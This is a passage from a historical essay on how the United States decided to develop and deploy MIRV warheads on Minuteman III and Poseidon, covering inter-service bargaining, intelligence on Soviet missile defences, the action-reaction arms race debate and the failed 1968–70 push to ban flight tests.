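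of the lethality of the large one. Suppose the large warhead had a 90% chance of destroying a particular silo. By the same rule, one small warhead would have a chance of about 47%, and three of them aimed at the same silo would have a chance of about 85%. A commander who cared mostly about silos would be giving up a simple missile for a complicated one that did the job slightly worse.

For other targets MIRV was clearly better. American intelligence estimated in 1964 that almost two-thirds of the "time-urgent" Soviet targets, those that planners wanted to hit immediately, were still soft. Minuteman could also reach 222 major cities, which held a quarter of the Soviet population and 60% of Soviet industry. A 170-kiloton warhead was more than enough for any of these targets, and a missile with three warheads could hit three of them. The Pentagon therefore judged the Mark 12 adequate, and the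 designers gave up some yield to save weight.

The Air Staff, the service's headquarters in Washington, had a different worry, because it wanted a larger Minuteman force. Its best argument for one was the growing list of targets, and that argument became much weaker if each missile could hit three of them. Ruchonnet describes a feeling among the staff that supporting MIRV would hurt their case, and adds that this was "precisely the advantage" McNamara saw in it. Once McNamara's limit on the number of missiles had held, opposing MIRV could no longer help the staff get a larger force, and putting more warheads on each missile was the only way to get more warheads.

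Strategic Air Command could also expect a heavy warhead. The Air Force had included a heavy version of the Mark 12 in its plans since August 1962. In the summer of 1964 the Pentagon agreed to pay for design work on a revised version, the Mark 17, which would go on some Minuteman and submarine missiles while others carried the Mark 12. The timing is consistent with a deal to win the Air Force's consent, but Ruchonnet doesn't mention an explicit one, and attributes the heavy warhead's long survival to the faction that wanted large yields. A deal may not have been necessary, because a general who disliked small warheads could accept the Mark 12 as part of a mixed force as long as the Mark 17 was in the programme.

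The Mark 17 may have been a concession to the Air Force, but the Pentagon cancelled it in January 1968 because its yield was too small an improvement over that of the warhead Minuteman II already carried. That warhead stayed in service, so Strategic Air Command still had some large single warheads.

Some officers may also have expected better accuracy to make up for the small warheads. In 1964 a panel of Project Forecast, a large Air Force study of future technology, predicted that missiles would land exactly on target by 1975. This was far too optimistic, but a more moderate version appeared in the Pen-X study, a seven-month review of missile payloads for Brown's office. According to one of its papers, three Mark 12s on a Minuteman II would be useful mainly against soft targets, but better guidance could let them attack hard ones in the early 1970s. Officers who wanted to destroy silos could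 therefore support the same missile as officials who wanted to cover airfields.

The Air Force did not accept every reduction in yield. Early in 1965 Brown's office received a study of the Mark 18, a much smaller vehicle weighing about 150 pounds. A Minuteman II could carry seven of them without decoys. The Mark 18 would have given McNamara more warheads per missile than the Mark 12, but nobody authorised it. More than ten years later the Air Force was still studying such payloads and had not found one good enough to replace the Mark 12.

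### The Navy: a larger missile and an accuracy "goal"

The Navy's missiles belonged to its Special Projects Office, which had developed Polaris in about five years. The office was unusually independent, because its director answered to the Secretary of the Navy (Paul Nitze, from late 1963) and not to the Navy's ordinary bureaus. It was famous for a scheduling technique called PERT, in which engineers estimated how long each task would take and a computer found the chain of tasks most likely to delay the whole project. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote the classic study of Polaris, concluded that the office often used PERT to hide the older, more personal methods by which it ran the programme. Robert Frosch, who had helped authorise Sapolsky's research while a senior Navy official, later said that such techniques served to "flim-flam some of the pseudo-watchdogs". The office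 therefore already had practice in handling outsiders when the Pentagon started to give it instructions about Poseidon.

The office was originally to be disbanded when Polaris was finished, so it had an obvious interest in a successor. It proposed a larger missile, the Polaris B-3, whose basic design did not yet include MIRV, but the Navy did not get the money it requested in the fiscal year 1965 budget. In November 1963 Brown told the office to define a successor to Polaris that could get through defences around Soviet cities. A year later the Pentagon directed the office to include MIRV and advanced guidance, and in January 1965 Johnson announced the resulting missile, Poseidon.

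The Navy's case looks more like a bargain than the Air Force's does. The Navy's missile office got the large missile it had failed to get a year earlier, and McNamara's civilians got the features they wanted in it. Poseidon weighed 64,000 pounds, against 36,000 for the Polaris A-3, and could carry up to 14 warheads. The Navy planned to refit 31 of its 41 missile submarines to carry it, although it also wanted new ships. The refits were slow and expensive, and the first submarine was out of service for about two years.

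The two sides still disagreed about accuracy. McNamara's office wanted Poseidon to be able to destroy silos, and so did some people in the Navy. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, had shown interest in a missile for hard targets in November 1962, though that mission was later dropped. *NWAS Poseidon*, on the naval history site Naval Gazing, says that many advocates of better accuracy hoped to end the Air Force's monopoly on attacking such targets. But Rear Admiral Levering Smith, who had been the technical head of Polaris and became director of the Special Projects Office in February 1965, was wary because he wanted to keep Poseidon's purpose distinct from that of the Air Force's missiles. He was probably right to be, since a missile on a hidden submarine was better than Minuteman for retaliating against cities but would have to compete with Minuteman's superior accuracy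 if it were meant to destroy silos.

When McNamara's office asked for a 50% improvement on the accuracy of the Polaris A-3, Smith did not refuse, but he got it to list the improvement as a "development goal" instead of a "development requirement". The programme could then fall short of the target without having failed. Smith defended the wording on technical grounds. His office could measure how far a missile missed in a test, but it did not fully control the tests, so it could not always tell why the missile had missed. It therefore did not want to guarantee the improvement.

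Each Poseidon warhead had a yield of about 40 kilotons, a fifth that of each A-3 warhead, so at the same accuracy it was only about a third as lethal against a silo. Halving the CEP would quadruple its lethality, making it about 1.4 times as lethal as the A-3 warhead. Officials often said that Poseidon, with twice the payload and twice the accuracy of the A-3, would be eight times as effective against hard targets. Accuracy contributes a factor of four to that figure, so without the improvement in accuracy Poseidon would be only twice as effective.

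The Air Force's contract with Autonetics for the Minuteman II guidance system set only a goal for how long the system should run between failures. The guidance sets failed so often that about 40% of the Minuteman IIs on duty were out of action at any one time. Early in 1967, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, who ran the programme, complained that the figure had never been a firm specification. An official at the same meeting observed that Autonetics was making money by replacing its own faulty equipment.

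### How the Navy avoided the Air Force's warheads

McNamara liked the services to share equipment, and in October 1963 Brown asked the Air Force and Navy to study using the Mark 12 on both Minuteman and Polaris. The two services signed an agreement to manage it jointly in January 1964. The Navy wanted a warhead that could survive much more radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion than the Air Force had asked for. The designers adopted the Navy's standard for the shared vehicle, so the Air Force had to develop its warhead to a specification that the Navy had largely written.

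The Navy then left the Mark 12 program. The Atomic Energy Commission had started work on even smaller warheads, and in September 1964 Brown's office set up a joint study group on them with the Navy and the commission. This led to the Mark 3, which became Poseidon's own re-entry vehicle. A Pentagon study helped Smith by concluding that many small MIRVs were better than large single warheads with elaborate decoys. The formal requirement that the Mark 12 also fit submarine missiles lasted until October 1967, long after it had ceased to have any practical effect.

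The Mark 17 was harder to avoid because it had strong supporters. Avco designed it for the Air Force with an intended yield of several megatons, enough to destroy a silo without great accuracy. People who wanted Poseidon to attack silos therefore wanted it to carry the Mark 17. Engineers at Kearfott, a guidance company that the Special Projects Office did not usually work with, proposed making the missile more accurate instead. Submarine missiles were less accurate than land-based ones partly because a submarine's navigation system could not determine its position and heading exactly. Kearfott's engineers argued that a missile could correct most of the resulting error by sighting on a single well-chosen star during flight. In 1966 Lockheed reported that with this kind of guidance the small Mark 3 could destroy hard targets, so Poseidon did not need the Mark 17. The Special Projects Office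 agreed to drop it.

The star-sighting system never went to sea on Poseidon because senators blocked it in 1969, fearing that so much accuracy would upset deterrence. The Navy had used the promise of accuracy to get rid of the heavy warhead, and now it did not have to deploy the star-sighting system either. Poseidon therefore entered service as roughly the missile Smith had wanted, though there is no sign that he planned it this way, and he could not have predicted what the Senate would do.

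This makes the instruction of November 1964 weaker evidence than it first appears. *The Origin of MIRV* correctly treats it as proof that the Pentagon wanted Poseidon to attack hard targets. But the people who had to carry it out reduced it to a goal, and the missile they built was good for attacking cities, airfields and other soft targets.

### The dates of the decisions

The sources do not agree about when the government decided to build MIRV. This is partly because there was no single decision.

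- **August to October 1963.** Autonetics sends the Air Force an unrequested proposal for a bus. Two months later General Electric receives the contract for the Mark 12.
- **March or June 1964.** *The Origin of MIRV* dates the authorisation of the Mark 12 to March. Ruchonnet puts the final go-ahead in June, when the Pentagon issued its requirements for the warhead, and says that the system was still a cluster for one target.
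- **Summer 1964.** In a summary of questions and answers, Ruchonnet says that the decision to put MIRVs on Minuteman II came in the middle of 1964. But the same history's detailed account of that summer has officials choosing clusters for both Minuteman and the Navy's new missile.
- **October and November 1964.** The Air Force amends General Electric's contract to include a mechanism for releasing MIRVs. The Pentagon gives the Navy its instruction about Poseidon. On 24 November the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission changes the warhead's requirements so that the Mark 12 can be used in a MIRV.
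- **January 1965.** Johnson announces Poseidon. Autonetics gets permission to write specifications for the bus and choose subcontractors.
- **Spring 1965.** McNamara and Brown decide to fund MIRV for Minuteman II in fiscal year 1966. Ruchonnet gives both "early spring" and April.
- **July 1965.** Autonetics receives the contract for full development of the bus.
- **March 1966.** The Pentagon authorises Minuteman III.

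The budget explains some of the confusion over dates. Officials reviewed the plans for fiscal year 1966 in the autumn of 1964, but the fiscal year began in July 1965, so the autumn and spring dates may be two steps in approving the same money. The mid-1964 date is harder to defend, because Ruchonnet's own narrative contradicts it. October and November 1964 are the best supported, since a contract, an instruction to the Navy and a change to the warhead's requirements all date from then.

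The Pentagon's Pen-X study, which favoured small multiple warheads against missile defences, can't have been the reason the MIRV programme started. It dates from mid-1965, when the Air Force had already been paying for a way to release MIRVs for more than half a year. The study may well have protected the programme and helped Minuteman III get approval, and the OSD Historical Office credits it with helping to "clinch the case" for MIRV.

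In the spring of 1965 the plan still put only two Mark 12s on each Minuteman II, probably to recover range that the missile had lost as its payload grew heavier. A year later, a larger third stage led to the three-warhead missile. At that point the Air Force recommended skipping the usual step in which a contractor had to define the work before starting it, and McNamara's office agreed, so that production of the new stage could begin as soon as possible.

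### Who was pushing whom

Civilian officials also wanted MIRV, although people often imagine them reluctantly giving in to generals and admirals. The physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the government for decades, says in a passage reproduced in *The Origin of MIRV* that McNamara wanted it in case the Soviet Union built a missile defence, while the military wanted it "simply because more warheads are better". That explanation fits the Ballistic Systems Division but is too simple for the military as a whole. LeMay wanted larger warheads, and the Air Staff wanted more warheads on more missiles.

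Much of the pressure went from the Pentagon's civilians to the services. Brown's office stopped the Air Force's plan for single warheads in December 1962. It asked the services to share the Mark 12, told the Navy to design a successor to Polaris, and brought the Navy together with the Atomic Energy Commission to work on smaller warheads. The civilians also had to press the Special Projects Office, whose director did not want a capability against silos, to accept one.

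Pressure also came from below, mostly from industry. Autonetics, the rocket-engine maker Rocketdyne and Ford-Philco's Aeronutronic division each paid for their own studies of the bus. The engineers who first worked on it wanted a platform that could release warheads and decoys together, in a flat pattern, at controlled intervals. Only a small change was then needed for the platform to leave that plane and send warheads to separate targets. Sapolsky reports that the Navy's missile office also got the idea from an Air Force contractor, in the summer of 1964. By then, the Autonetics bus proposal was a year old. Contractors therefore brought a nearly finished idea to civilians who had their own reasons to want it, and neither group needed the Air Staff's enthusiasm.

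But McNamara could not simply order the services to cooperate. In the same years he was trying to make the Air Force and Navy share a fighter aircraft, the F-111. From August 1966 to January 1968 he met the manufacturers every week or two, usually on a Saturday, to go through engineering details. The Navy still got out of its version. Paul Ignatius, who became Secretary of the Navy in 1967, recalled that feelings had become so strong that the Navy would have rejected the aircraft even if it had been excellent. The services agreed on MIRV more easily, partly because the Navy was allowed its own missile, its own re-entry vehicle and a looser accuracy requirement.

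This is good evidence for the bureaucratic politics explanation. The offices supported MIRV for different reasons, some of them incompatible. McNamara wanted it so that he could refuse the Air Force more missiles. The Air Staff disliked it for the same reason and accepted it only when it could no longer get those missiles. We can identify concessions that came with the Navy's consent, but the Mark 17 is only likely to have been a concession to the Air Force.

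Bargaining explains the form of the weapons better than it explains why the United States built MIRVs at all. It accounts for the two different re-entry vehicles, the goal for Poseidon's accuracy and the long life of the Mark 17. But McNamara already had two strong reasons to want MIRV, to penetrate defences and to cover more targets, and his office had compared it with decoys, heavier warheads and more missiles. Ruchonnet thinks the United States would probably have adopted MIRV for either reason alone. This is speculation by someone who approved of the outcome, but it's hard to see which office would have stopped McNamara if he had offered the services less.

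None of the opponents wanted to prevent MIRV altogether. LeMay objected to the yield, the Air Staff to losing missiles, and Smith to the demand for accuracy. MIRV's supporters could satisfy each of them by changing the terms, or outlast them. Ruchonnet found no record of a technical argument against the concept, and writes that members of Congress began to make political arguments against it in the last stages of development.

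Few people outside the programme could have objected sooner. Johnson's announcement of Poseidon mentioned more flexible targeting, and McNamara later spoke of using submarine missiles to limit damage to the United States, which meant attacking Soviet weapons before they could be launched. But according to Sapolsky, only a few people in the Navy's own programme fully understood that the missile's purpose might have changed. Officials had described the change to them as insurance, with little discussion of what it was insurance against.

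## 1965 to 1968: Soviet missile defence becomes the stated reason

McNamara told the public about MIRV in September 1967, in an interview with *Life* magazine. In the main passage, which Krepon reproduces in *Why MIRV?*, McNamara gave two military reasons: more warheads would exhaust Soviet defences, and smaller warheads would better match their targets. He also spoke of "capitalizing on a major new technological advance", which is not really a military reason.

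By 1969 the Pentagon was relying mostly on the first reason. John Foster told a House committee that year that MIRV was a "hedge" in case the Soviet Union put missile defences around a number of cities. He said MIRV could become a subject for negotiation if it turned out that the Soviets were not doing this.

Getting past Soviet defences was easier to defend in public than covering more targets. Many of the extra targets were military, so a weapon meant to cover them could look like a first-strike weapon, while one meant to get past defences only preserved the ability to retaliate. As York told the Senate, some supporters of an American missile defence relied on this contrast when they called Soviet multiple warheads dangerous and American ones harmless. But anyone who justified MIRV by Soviet defences had to show that those defences existed, or soon would.

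### What American intelligence knew about Galosh and Tallinn

Analysts expected Soviet missile defences well before they saw any. Ruchonnet writes that American planners assumed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was working on them, and had confirmation in 1960. In a joint forecast in March 1963, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the intelligence agencies judged that missile defence "may be the largest new Soviet military program" of the coming years. The Soviet Union did not seem to be trying to match the number of American missiles, and the analysts thought it might use defences to make up the difference. Engineers had then been discussing MIRV for only a few months.

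In CIA's *NIE 11-3-65*, which the United States Intelligence Board approved on 18 November 1965, the intelligence agencies concluded for the first time that the Soviet Union had begun deploying missile defences. They expected the system around Moscow, which used the Galosh interceptor, to start working in 1967 or, more probably, 1968. They did not know how it would function or how well it would perform, but they believed that the Soviet Union would go on to defend other major cities and industrial areas, and could cover 20 to 30 areas by 1975.

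*Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson* (1966) summarised the new intelligence estimate. The Soviets had been building a missile defence system around Moscow since 1962, and there was no sign of the same system anywhere else. Richard Helms thought it would probably work well against a small attack by existing American ICBMs, but could not cope with a very heavy attack or with Polaris missiles coming from certain directions. So the United States already had some ways to get past the Moscow defence without MIRV.

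The agencies disagreed about the purpose of a second system, which Americans named after the Estonian city of Tallinn. The Soviets were building it in several places, so if it was a missile defence, it was much more serious than Galosh. Helms thought it was probably meant for fast, high-flying aircraft, but could not rule out missile defence. The State Department, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of the National Security Agency agreed with him. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force thought it was more likely to be a missile defence that could also shoot down aircraft.

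The services' procurement interests do not fully explain this split. The Army wanted its own missile defence and could use evidence of a Soviet one to justify it. But the Navy's intelligence officers took the less alarming view, even though the Navy was developing Poseidon, which officials were justifying partly as a way to get through Soviet defences.

The Moscow system stayed small. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, written after the 1972 treaty had set a limit of 100 launchers, analysts counted only 64. They thought these could probably deal with about 45 objects, including decoys. Here is how the main intelligence judgements line up with the decisions on MIRV:

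| Date | Intelligence on Soviet defences | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| March 1963 | Missile defence may become the largest new Soviet programme | Engineers are discussing MIRV, but nobody has approved it |
| October to November 1964 | The Soviet army parades Galosh | The Air Force adds a MIRV release mechanism to a contract; the Pentagon tells the Navy to include MIRV |
| July 1965 | No agreed finding of deployment yet | The Air Force orders full development of the bus |
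| November 1965 | Deployment has begun at Moscow | Minuteman III is four months from approval |
| November 1966 | Galosh is at Moscow only; the agencies disagree about Tallinn | Minuteman III and Poseidon are both in development |

### What Foster and Laird told the Senate

In 1968 Senator Mike Mansfield asked Foster whether the United States had developed MIRV in response to the discovery of the Moscow system. Foster answered "Not entirely" and explained, as described earlier, that planners had more targets than missiles. *The Origin of MIRV* includes the full exchange, in which Foster added that people then found that the existing MIRV concept could "equally well be used against ABM". If Foster was right, penetrating missile defences was a second use for a weapon its designers already wanted.

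Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1969, went further that March. Senator Claiborne Pell suggested several times that MIRV was a response to Galosh, and each time Laird declined to agree. Laird, who had worked on defence appropriations as a congressman, told Pell that Congress had started to fund MIRV before anyone in Washington knew that Galosh "was in being".

The dates support Laird in ruling out a reaction to a deployed Soviet missile defence, but MIRV could still have been a reaction to a forecast of one. The Air Force had paid for a MIRV release mechanism about a year before the agencies concluded that deployment had begun. However, the 1963 estimate shows that officials already expected a defence.

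Laird also had a reason to deny the connection. The hearing was about Safeguard, the missile defence that the Nixon administration wanted to build. If the United States had responded to a small Soviet defence by multiplying its warheads, senators could expect the Soviet Union to respond to Safeguard in the same way. York opposed Safeguard, so he had an incentive to show that defences provoke more warheads. Foster's 1968 answer is harder to explain this way because it came before the fight over Safeguard. But he was speaking to the committee that appropriated the money, where it helped to have more than one use for a weapon.

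Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who supported Safeguard, told the Senate in 1969 that a cluster of warheads is enough to counter a missile defence and that independent aiming is for "dispersed, vulnerable targets". His argument is good for the defences that planners imagined around 1960 but weaker for Galosh, whose large explosion gave the attacker a reason to spread the warheads with a bus. Wohlstetter was still at least partly right, because a bus can spread warheads around one city without being able to send them to different cities.

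### McNamara's theory of the arms race

McNamara gave the best-known statement of the action-reaction theory on 18 September 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco. In the same speech he announced a limited American missile defence against China, so he had to explain why the United States was not building a heavy one against the Soviet Union. According to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that the Soviets would add enough offensive weapons to cancel out the advantage.

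McNamara argued in general terms that a nuclear build-up by either the United States or the Soviet Union "necessarily" triggers a reaction by the other, whatever their intentions. He included "realistically potential actions", so a country may react to something its rival has not done yet. The argument appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), a post in which Krepon calls McNamara's speech "deeply conflicted".

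In the same passage McNamara warned of a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". If a weapon works well, he said, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than is prudent. This explanation differs from action and reaction because momentum does not need an opponent, though people often quote the two together. McNamara was arguing against a heavy missile defence and did not apply the warning to MIRV, which he had recommended to *Life* readers the same month.

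The American force was already so large that adding thousands of weapons in response to Soviet defences looks strange at first. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. If 400 of them reached the Soviet Union, they could destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. A defence would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the weapons on alert to prevent that.

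McNamara answered that planners must assume "a worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. They had to imagine that a surprise attack had already destroyed much of the American force, that the surviving weapons faced a better defence than the one at Moscow, and that some of those weapons failed. He had used a cruder rule in private in December 1962, when he told President Kennedy that his recommendation was to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it".

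Lead times gave planners a better reason to act early. The Air Force ordered full development of the bus in July 1965, and the first Minuteman III missiles entered service about five years later, in June 1970. Helms thought American intelligence could detect a new missile defence perhaps two or three years before it started working. If the Air Force had waited until it detected the defence to start on the bus, the defence could have been ready two or three years before the missile. McNamara had told Congress in 1963, more generally, that the Pentagon had to anticipate decisions its opponents might not yet have made.

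This justifies developing MIRV on the basis of a forecast, but it is a weaker argument for deploying it. Once the United States had tested the weapon, it needed less time to put it into service, so it could have waited longer to see what the Soviet Union built. When Foster spoke of a hedge, he could have meant either having the weapon ready to produce or putting it on hundreds of missiles.

George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who had worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1965, made uncertainty central to the theory. In his 1969 *Scientific American* article "The Dynamics of the Arms Race", he called reducing uncertainty about an adversary's intentions and capabilities a "sine qua non" of slowing the race. He wanted to break the "action-reaction chains" that seemed to drive it. On this view, MIRV was a particularly bad reaction because it increased uncertainty. York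 told the Senate that the United States could count Soviet missiles fairly confidently, but not the warheads inside them. The Soviet Union would have the same trouble with American missiles, and its planners would presumably also assume the worst.

### Seventy interceptors and 5,000 warheads

The most striking numbers for the action-reaction theory come from the testimony of York, who called Moscow's missile defence one of "history's most counter-productive moves". The Soviet Union had about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow. The American plan to put MIRVs on Minuteman and Poseidon would add about 5,000 warheads. Even if every interceptor worked, which York doubted, the defence could stop only about 70 of those warheads.

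The figure of 5,000 is about right. The Navy planned to convert 31 submarines with 16 missiles each, which makes 496 Poseidons, or 4,960 warheads at ten per missile. The Air Force eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, which adds 1,650. The missiles that these replaced carried 1,046 warheads if we count each Polaris cluster as one, or 2,038 if we count three warheads per cluster. The net increase was between about 4,600 and 5,600.

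Even if each of the 70 interceptors had destroyed a warhead, the United States would have needed only 70 more warheads to make up for the loss. Each Minuteman III added two, so 35 missiles would have been enough. The defence that actually existed therefore accounts for less than 2% of the increase in warheads.

The 1965 forecast better explains the size of the force. If the Soviet Union had defended 20 to 30 areas with 70 interceptors each, it would have had 1,400 to 2,100 interceptors. If an American planner expected to lose half of the added warheads to a surprise attack or mechanical failure, 2,500 would remain, 400 more than the higher interceptor figure. These assumptions are rough, and I would not put much weight on how closely the numbers match, but a force of this size looks like a response to the defence that analysts feared.

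The three links in York's spiral of reactions are not equally strong:

- **Soviet defence to American MIRV.** York dated the American reaction to 1965, but the Pentagon had told the Navy to include MIRV in November 1964. He also said in the same testimony that Soviet provocation was not the main cause of the early development work. His claim is really about the decision to deploy.
- **American MIRV to Soviet MIRV.** York said only that the American programme "probably" stimulated the Soviet one.
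- **Soviet MIRV to American defence.** In 1969 officials cited the three large warheads on the Soviet SS-9 missile as a reason to protect Minuteman with Safeguard. But McNamara had announced a missile defence in 1967, the year before the Soviet Union first tested those warheads. Wohlstetter (1969), in *The Case for Strategic Force Defense*, pointed out that the Johnson administration had already said its system could help protect Minuteman if the threat grew. The Soviet warheads therefore did more to change the purpose of the American defence than to start it.

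York also explained how a reaction could become much larger than the action that caused it. Suppose the United States built a defence against 50 to 100 Chinese missiles. China could aim them all at one small area, so every area, including Hawaii and Alaska, would need many interceptors. York thought a serious system would require thousands of interceptors. Soviet planners would then want enough warheads to get through any part of that defence, even after an American first strike. Even if planners on both sides were only being cautious, a defence against 100 Chinese missiles could lead the Soviet Union to add thousands of warheads.

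### Wohlstetter's figures and the replies

Wohlstetter attacked the whole theory in a 1974 essay in *Foreign Policy* and called action and reaction a "portentous tautology". He had a point, at least about the version of the theory in which countries react to forecasts.

Wohlstetter also tested the argument against American forecasts. If exaggerated fears drove the race, American officials should have overestimated Soviet forces. His 1976 essay "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" compares 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the annual statements of American defence secretaries between 1962 and 1972, with the true numbers. The middle of the forecast range was above the true number only twice, and even the top of the range reached it only nine times.

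In 1976 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. The total explosive power of the arsenal also fell, from a peak of two and a half times its 1972 level.

Two of Wohlstetter's critics, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, replied that nobody believed the Soviet threat was invariably overestimated. Wohlstetter then quoted Stone writing that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, argued that two countries can race at different speeds. Wohlstetter answered that American and Soviet spending had moved in opposite directions. Analysts at the Brookings Institution added overhead costs to the American strategic budget, which made its decline smaller, but their figure for 1962 was still nearly double the one for 1976.

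Michael Nacht argued that the forecasts had improved over time, because the predicted totals got closer to the real ones. Wohlstetter showed why this can mislead. If a forecaster predicts every year that the enemy will add 10 missiles, and it always adds 100, the first forecast is 10 against a true total of 100. The tenth is 910 against 1,000, which looks excellent only because the forecaster already knew about 900 of them. When Wohlstetter compared forecasts of new silos with the number the Soviets actually built, he found that the typical forecast was about a third of the true figure and that the forecasts were getting worse.

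An article in The New York Review of Books gave a better reply, arguing that Soviet forces had rarely exceeded the worst case that the intelligence agencies considered. Planners did not necessarily build for the expected case, so they could underestimate the Soviet Union and still plan for more than it built. In December 1966, the U.S. Department of Defense's draft memorandum to the president, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), acknowledged that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened ICBMs faster than analysts had forecast, but not exceeding the "higher than expected" case on which the Pentagon had based its programme.

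A more basic problem with applying Wohlstetter's test to MIRV is that it covered missiles and bombers but not missile defences. The agencies made the opposite mistake on defences and overestimated what the Soviet Union would build. In 1965 they believed it would extend its defences to other major cities, but it still defended only Moscow when the 1972 treaty limited both sides. This is one forecast against Wohlstetter's 51, but it bears most directly on MIRV.

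The spending figures are also weak evidence about MIRV, since McNamara wanted it partly to save money, and a country can buy more warheads while spending less. By Wohlstetter's own count, the number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, even though most of the MIRVs had not yet been deployed. The warheads' average yield fell by more than three quarters over the same period.

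More recently, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) made similar arguments in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, finding no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They support modernising American nuclear forces, and relied partly on interviews with former officials, many of whom were scathing about the theory. Most of their case concerns Soviet reactions to the United States, whereas the origin of MIRV depends on whether the United States reacted to the Soviet Union. They also quote an official Pentagon history by Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe, who found that close study of events supported no sweeping generalisation about action-reaction cycles. May and his colleagues said the same about "the momentum of science and technology", so their findings do not support replacing one single-cause explanation with another.

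### Deployed defences, expected defences or a later excuse

The main development decisions came before the Moscow system was deployed, so MIRVs are hard to explain as a reaction to that deployment. The system may still have sped up the work. In September 1966 a task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the United States was hurrying penetration aids into service because the Soviet Union was deploying defences. The Pentagon had approved Minuteman III that March, four months after the agencies concluded that deployment had begun. But engineers already needed a larger third stage to carry a useful payload, so Minuteman III might well have come at about the same time without the Moscow system.

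A reaction to expected defences fits the evidence much better, especially for the Navy. Harold Brown told the Navy in November 1963 to define a missile that could get through defences around Soviet cities, eight months after the agencies had predicted a large Soviet programme. The evidence is more mixed for Minuteman. The Air Force and its contractors had spent years studying how to penetrate defences, but if Foster was right, the shortage of missiles first led planners to aim the warheads separately.

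So officials did not invent the need to penetrate Soviet defences as an excuse after the fact, but they gave it more prominence once they had to defend MIRV in public, and they kept using it even as the forecast behind it proved wrong. In May 1969, a year before the first Minuteman III was deployed, a Colonel Wood argued that the United States had little need for further intelligence on Soviet missile defences. His paper, summarised in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, said the country had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far greater defence than the agencies then expected. The main exception was the possibility that the Soviet Union would turn Tallinn, which Wood's colleagues by then described as an anti-aircraft system, into a missile defence.

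## 1968 to 1970: the failed attempt to stop flight tests

Most of the organised opposition to MIRV came between the first flight test, in August 1968, and June 1970, when the first Minuteman III missiles entered service. More than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, about forty senators and the head of the government's arms control agency wanted to halt the tests, preferably by agreement with the Soviet Union. They focused on tests because after that stage neither country could see what the other was doing.

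### What satellites and radars could show

Satellite photographs let each side count the other's silos but not the warheads inside them. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs noted in 1969 that one silo might hold a single warhead or more than a dozen. To count them, an inspector would have to stand beside the missile while its owners removed the shielding. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory, and the committee suspected that the United States would not welcome them either.

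A flight test is harder to hide because the missile flies for thousands of miles, radars can follow it and the objects it releases, and it transmits telemetry, the radio signals its designers use to measure its performance. Neither government could directly check a ban on deploying MIRVs, but both could hope to check a ban on testing them. A test ban could also limit deployment, because no cautious government would rely on a missile it had never tested.

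A ban on MIRV flight tests was hard to write. In July 1969 Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, listed in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban* what both countries would have to stop testing: all multiple re-entry vehicles, anything that manoeuvred after the main rocket had burned out, any mechanism for releasing several vehicles, and penetration aids that work inside the atmosphere. The ban had to cover simple clusters of warheads because they are easy to confuse with MIRVs. American analysts already disagreed about whether the three warheads on the Soviet SS-9 were a simple cluster or the equivalent of a MIRV.

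But the Polaris A-3 also carried a cluster of warheads, and it made up most of the American missile force at sea. In *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems* (1969), General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected on their behalf that the Navy would have to stop test-firing the missile and would lose confidence in it. The MIRV bus was also closely related to the stages that put several satellites into orbit, so Perez thought that banning launches of several payloads would make secret development harder. But such a ban could also have stopped launches of American intelligence satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) describes Elliot Richardson of the State Department, in late September, still looking for a definition that would rule out MIRV tests but allow the satellite launches.

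Witnesses told the House committee that the Soviet Union might also cheat by testing a bus with only one re-entry vehicle, firing from deep inside its territory so that American sensors could track only part of the flight, or releasing the warheads in a cloud of chaff. Wheeler thought the Soviets could test the system on a shorter-range missile. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told President Nixon that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas American satellites searched. Even so, Helms expected to give timely warning of any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance.

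### How many tests are enough

The committee used the term "point of no return" for the moment when one side had tested MIRVs enough to trust them. After that, the other side would have to assume MIRVs were in its rival's silos and react accordingly.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a White House memorandum according to which the Air Force had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more by June 1970. A rough calculation shows what the remaining tests were worth. Suppose that every test succeeds. A missile that works only 65% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row:

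$$0.65^7 \approx 0.05$$

For 28 successes in a row, a missile that works 90% of the time has about the same chance:

$$0.90^{28} \approx 0.05$$

After seven perfect tests, a planner could be fairly sure only that the missile would work at least about two-thirds of the time. It would take 28 perfect tests to raise that figure to nine-tenths. These figures are only a guide, because engineers learn more from a test than whether it succeeded, and they change the design as they go.

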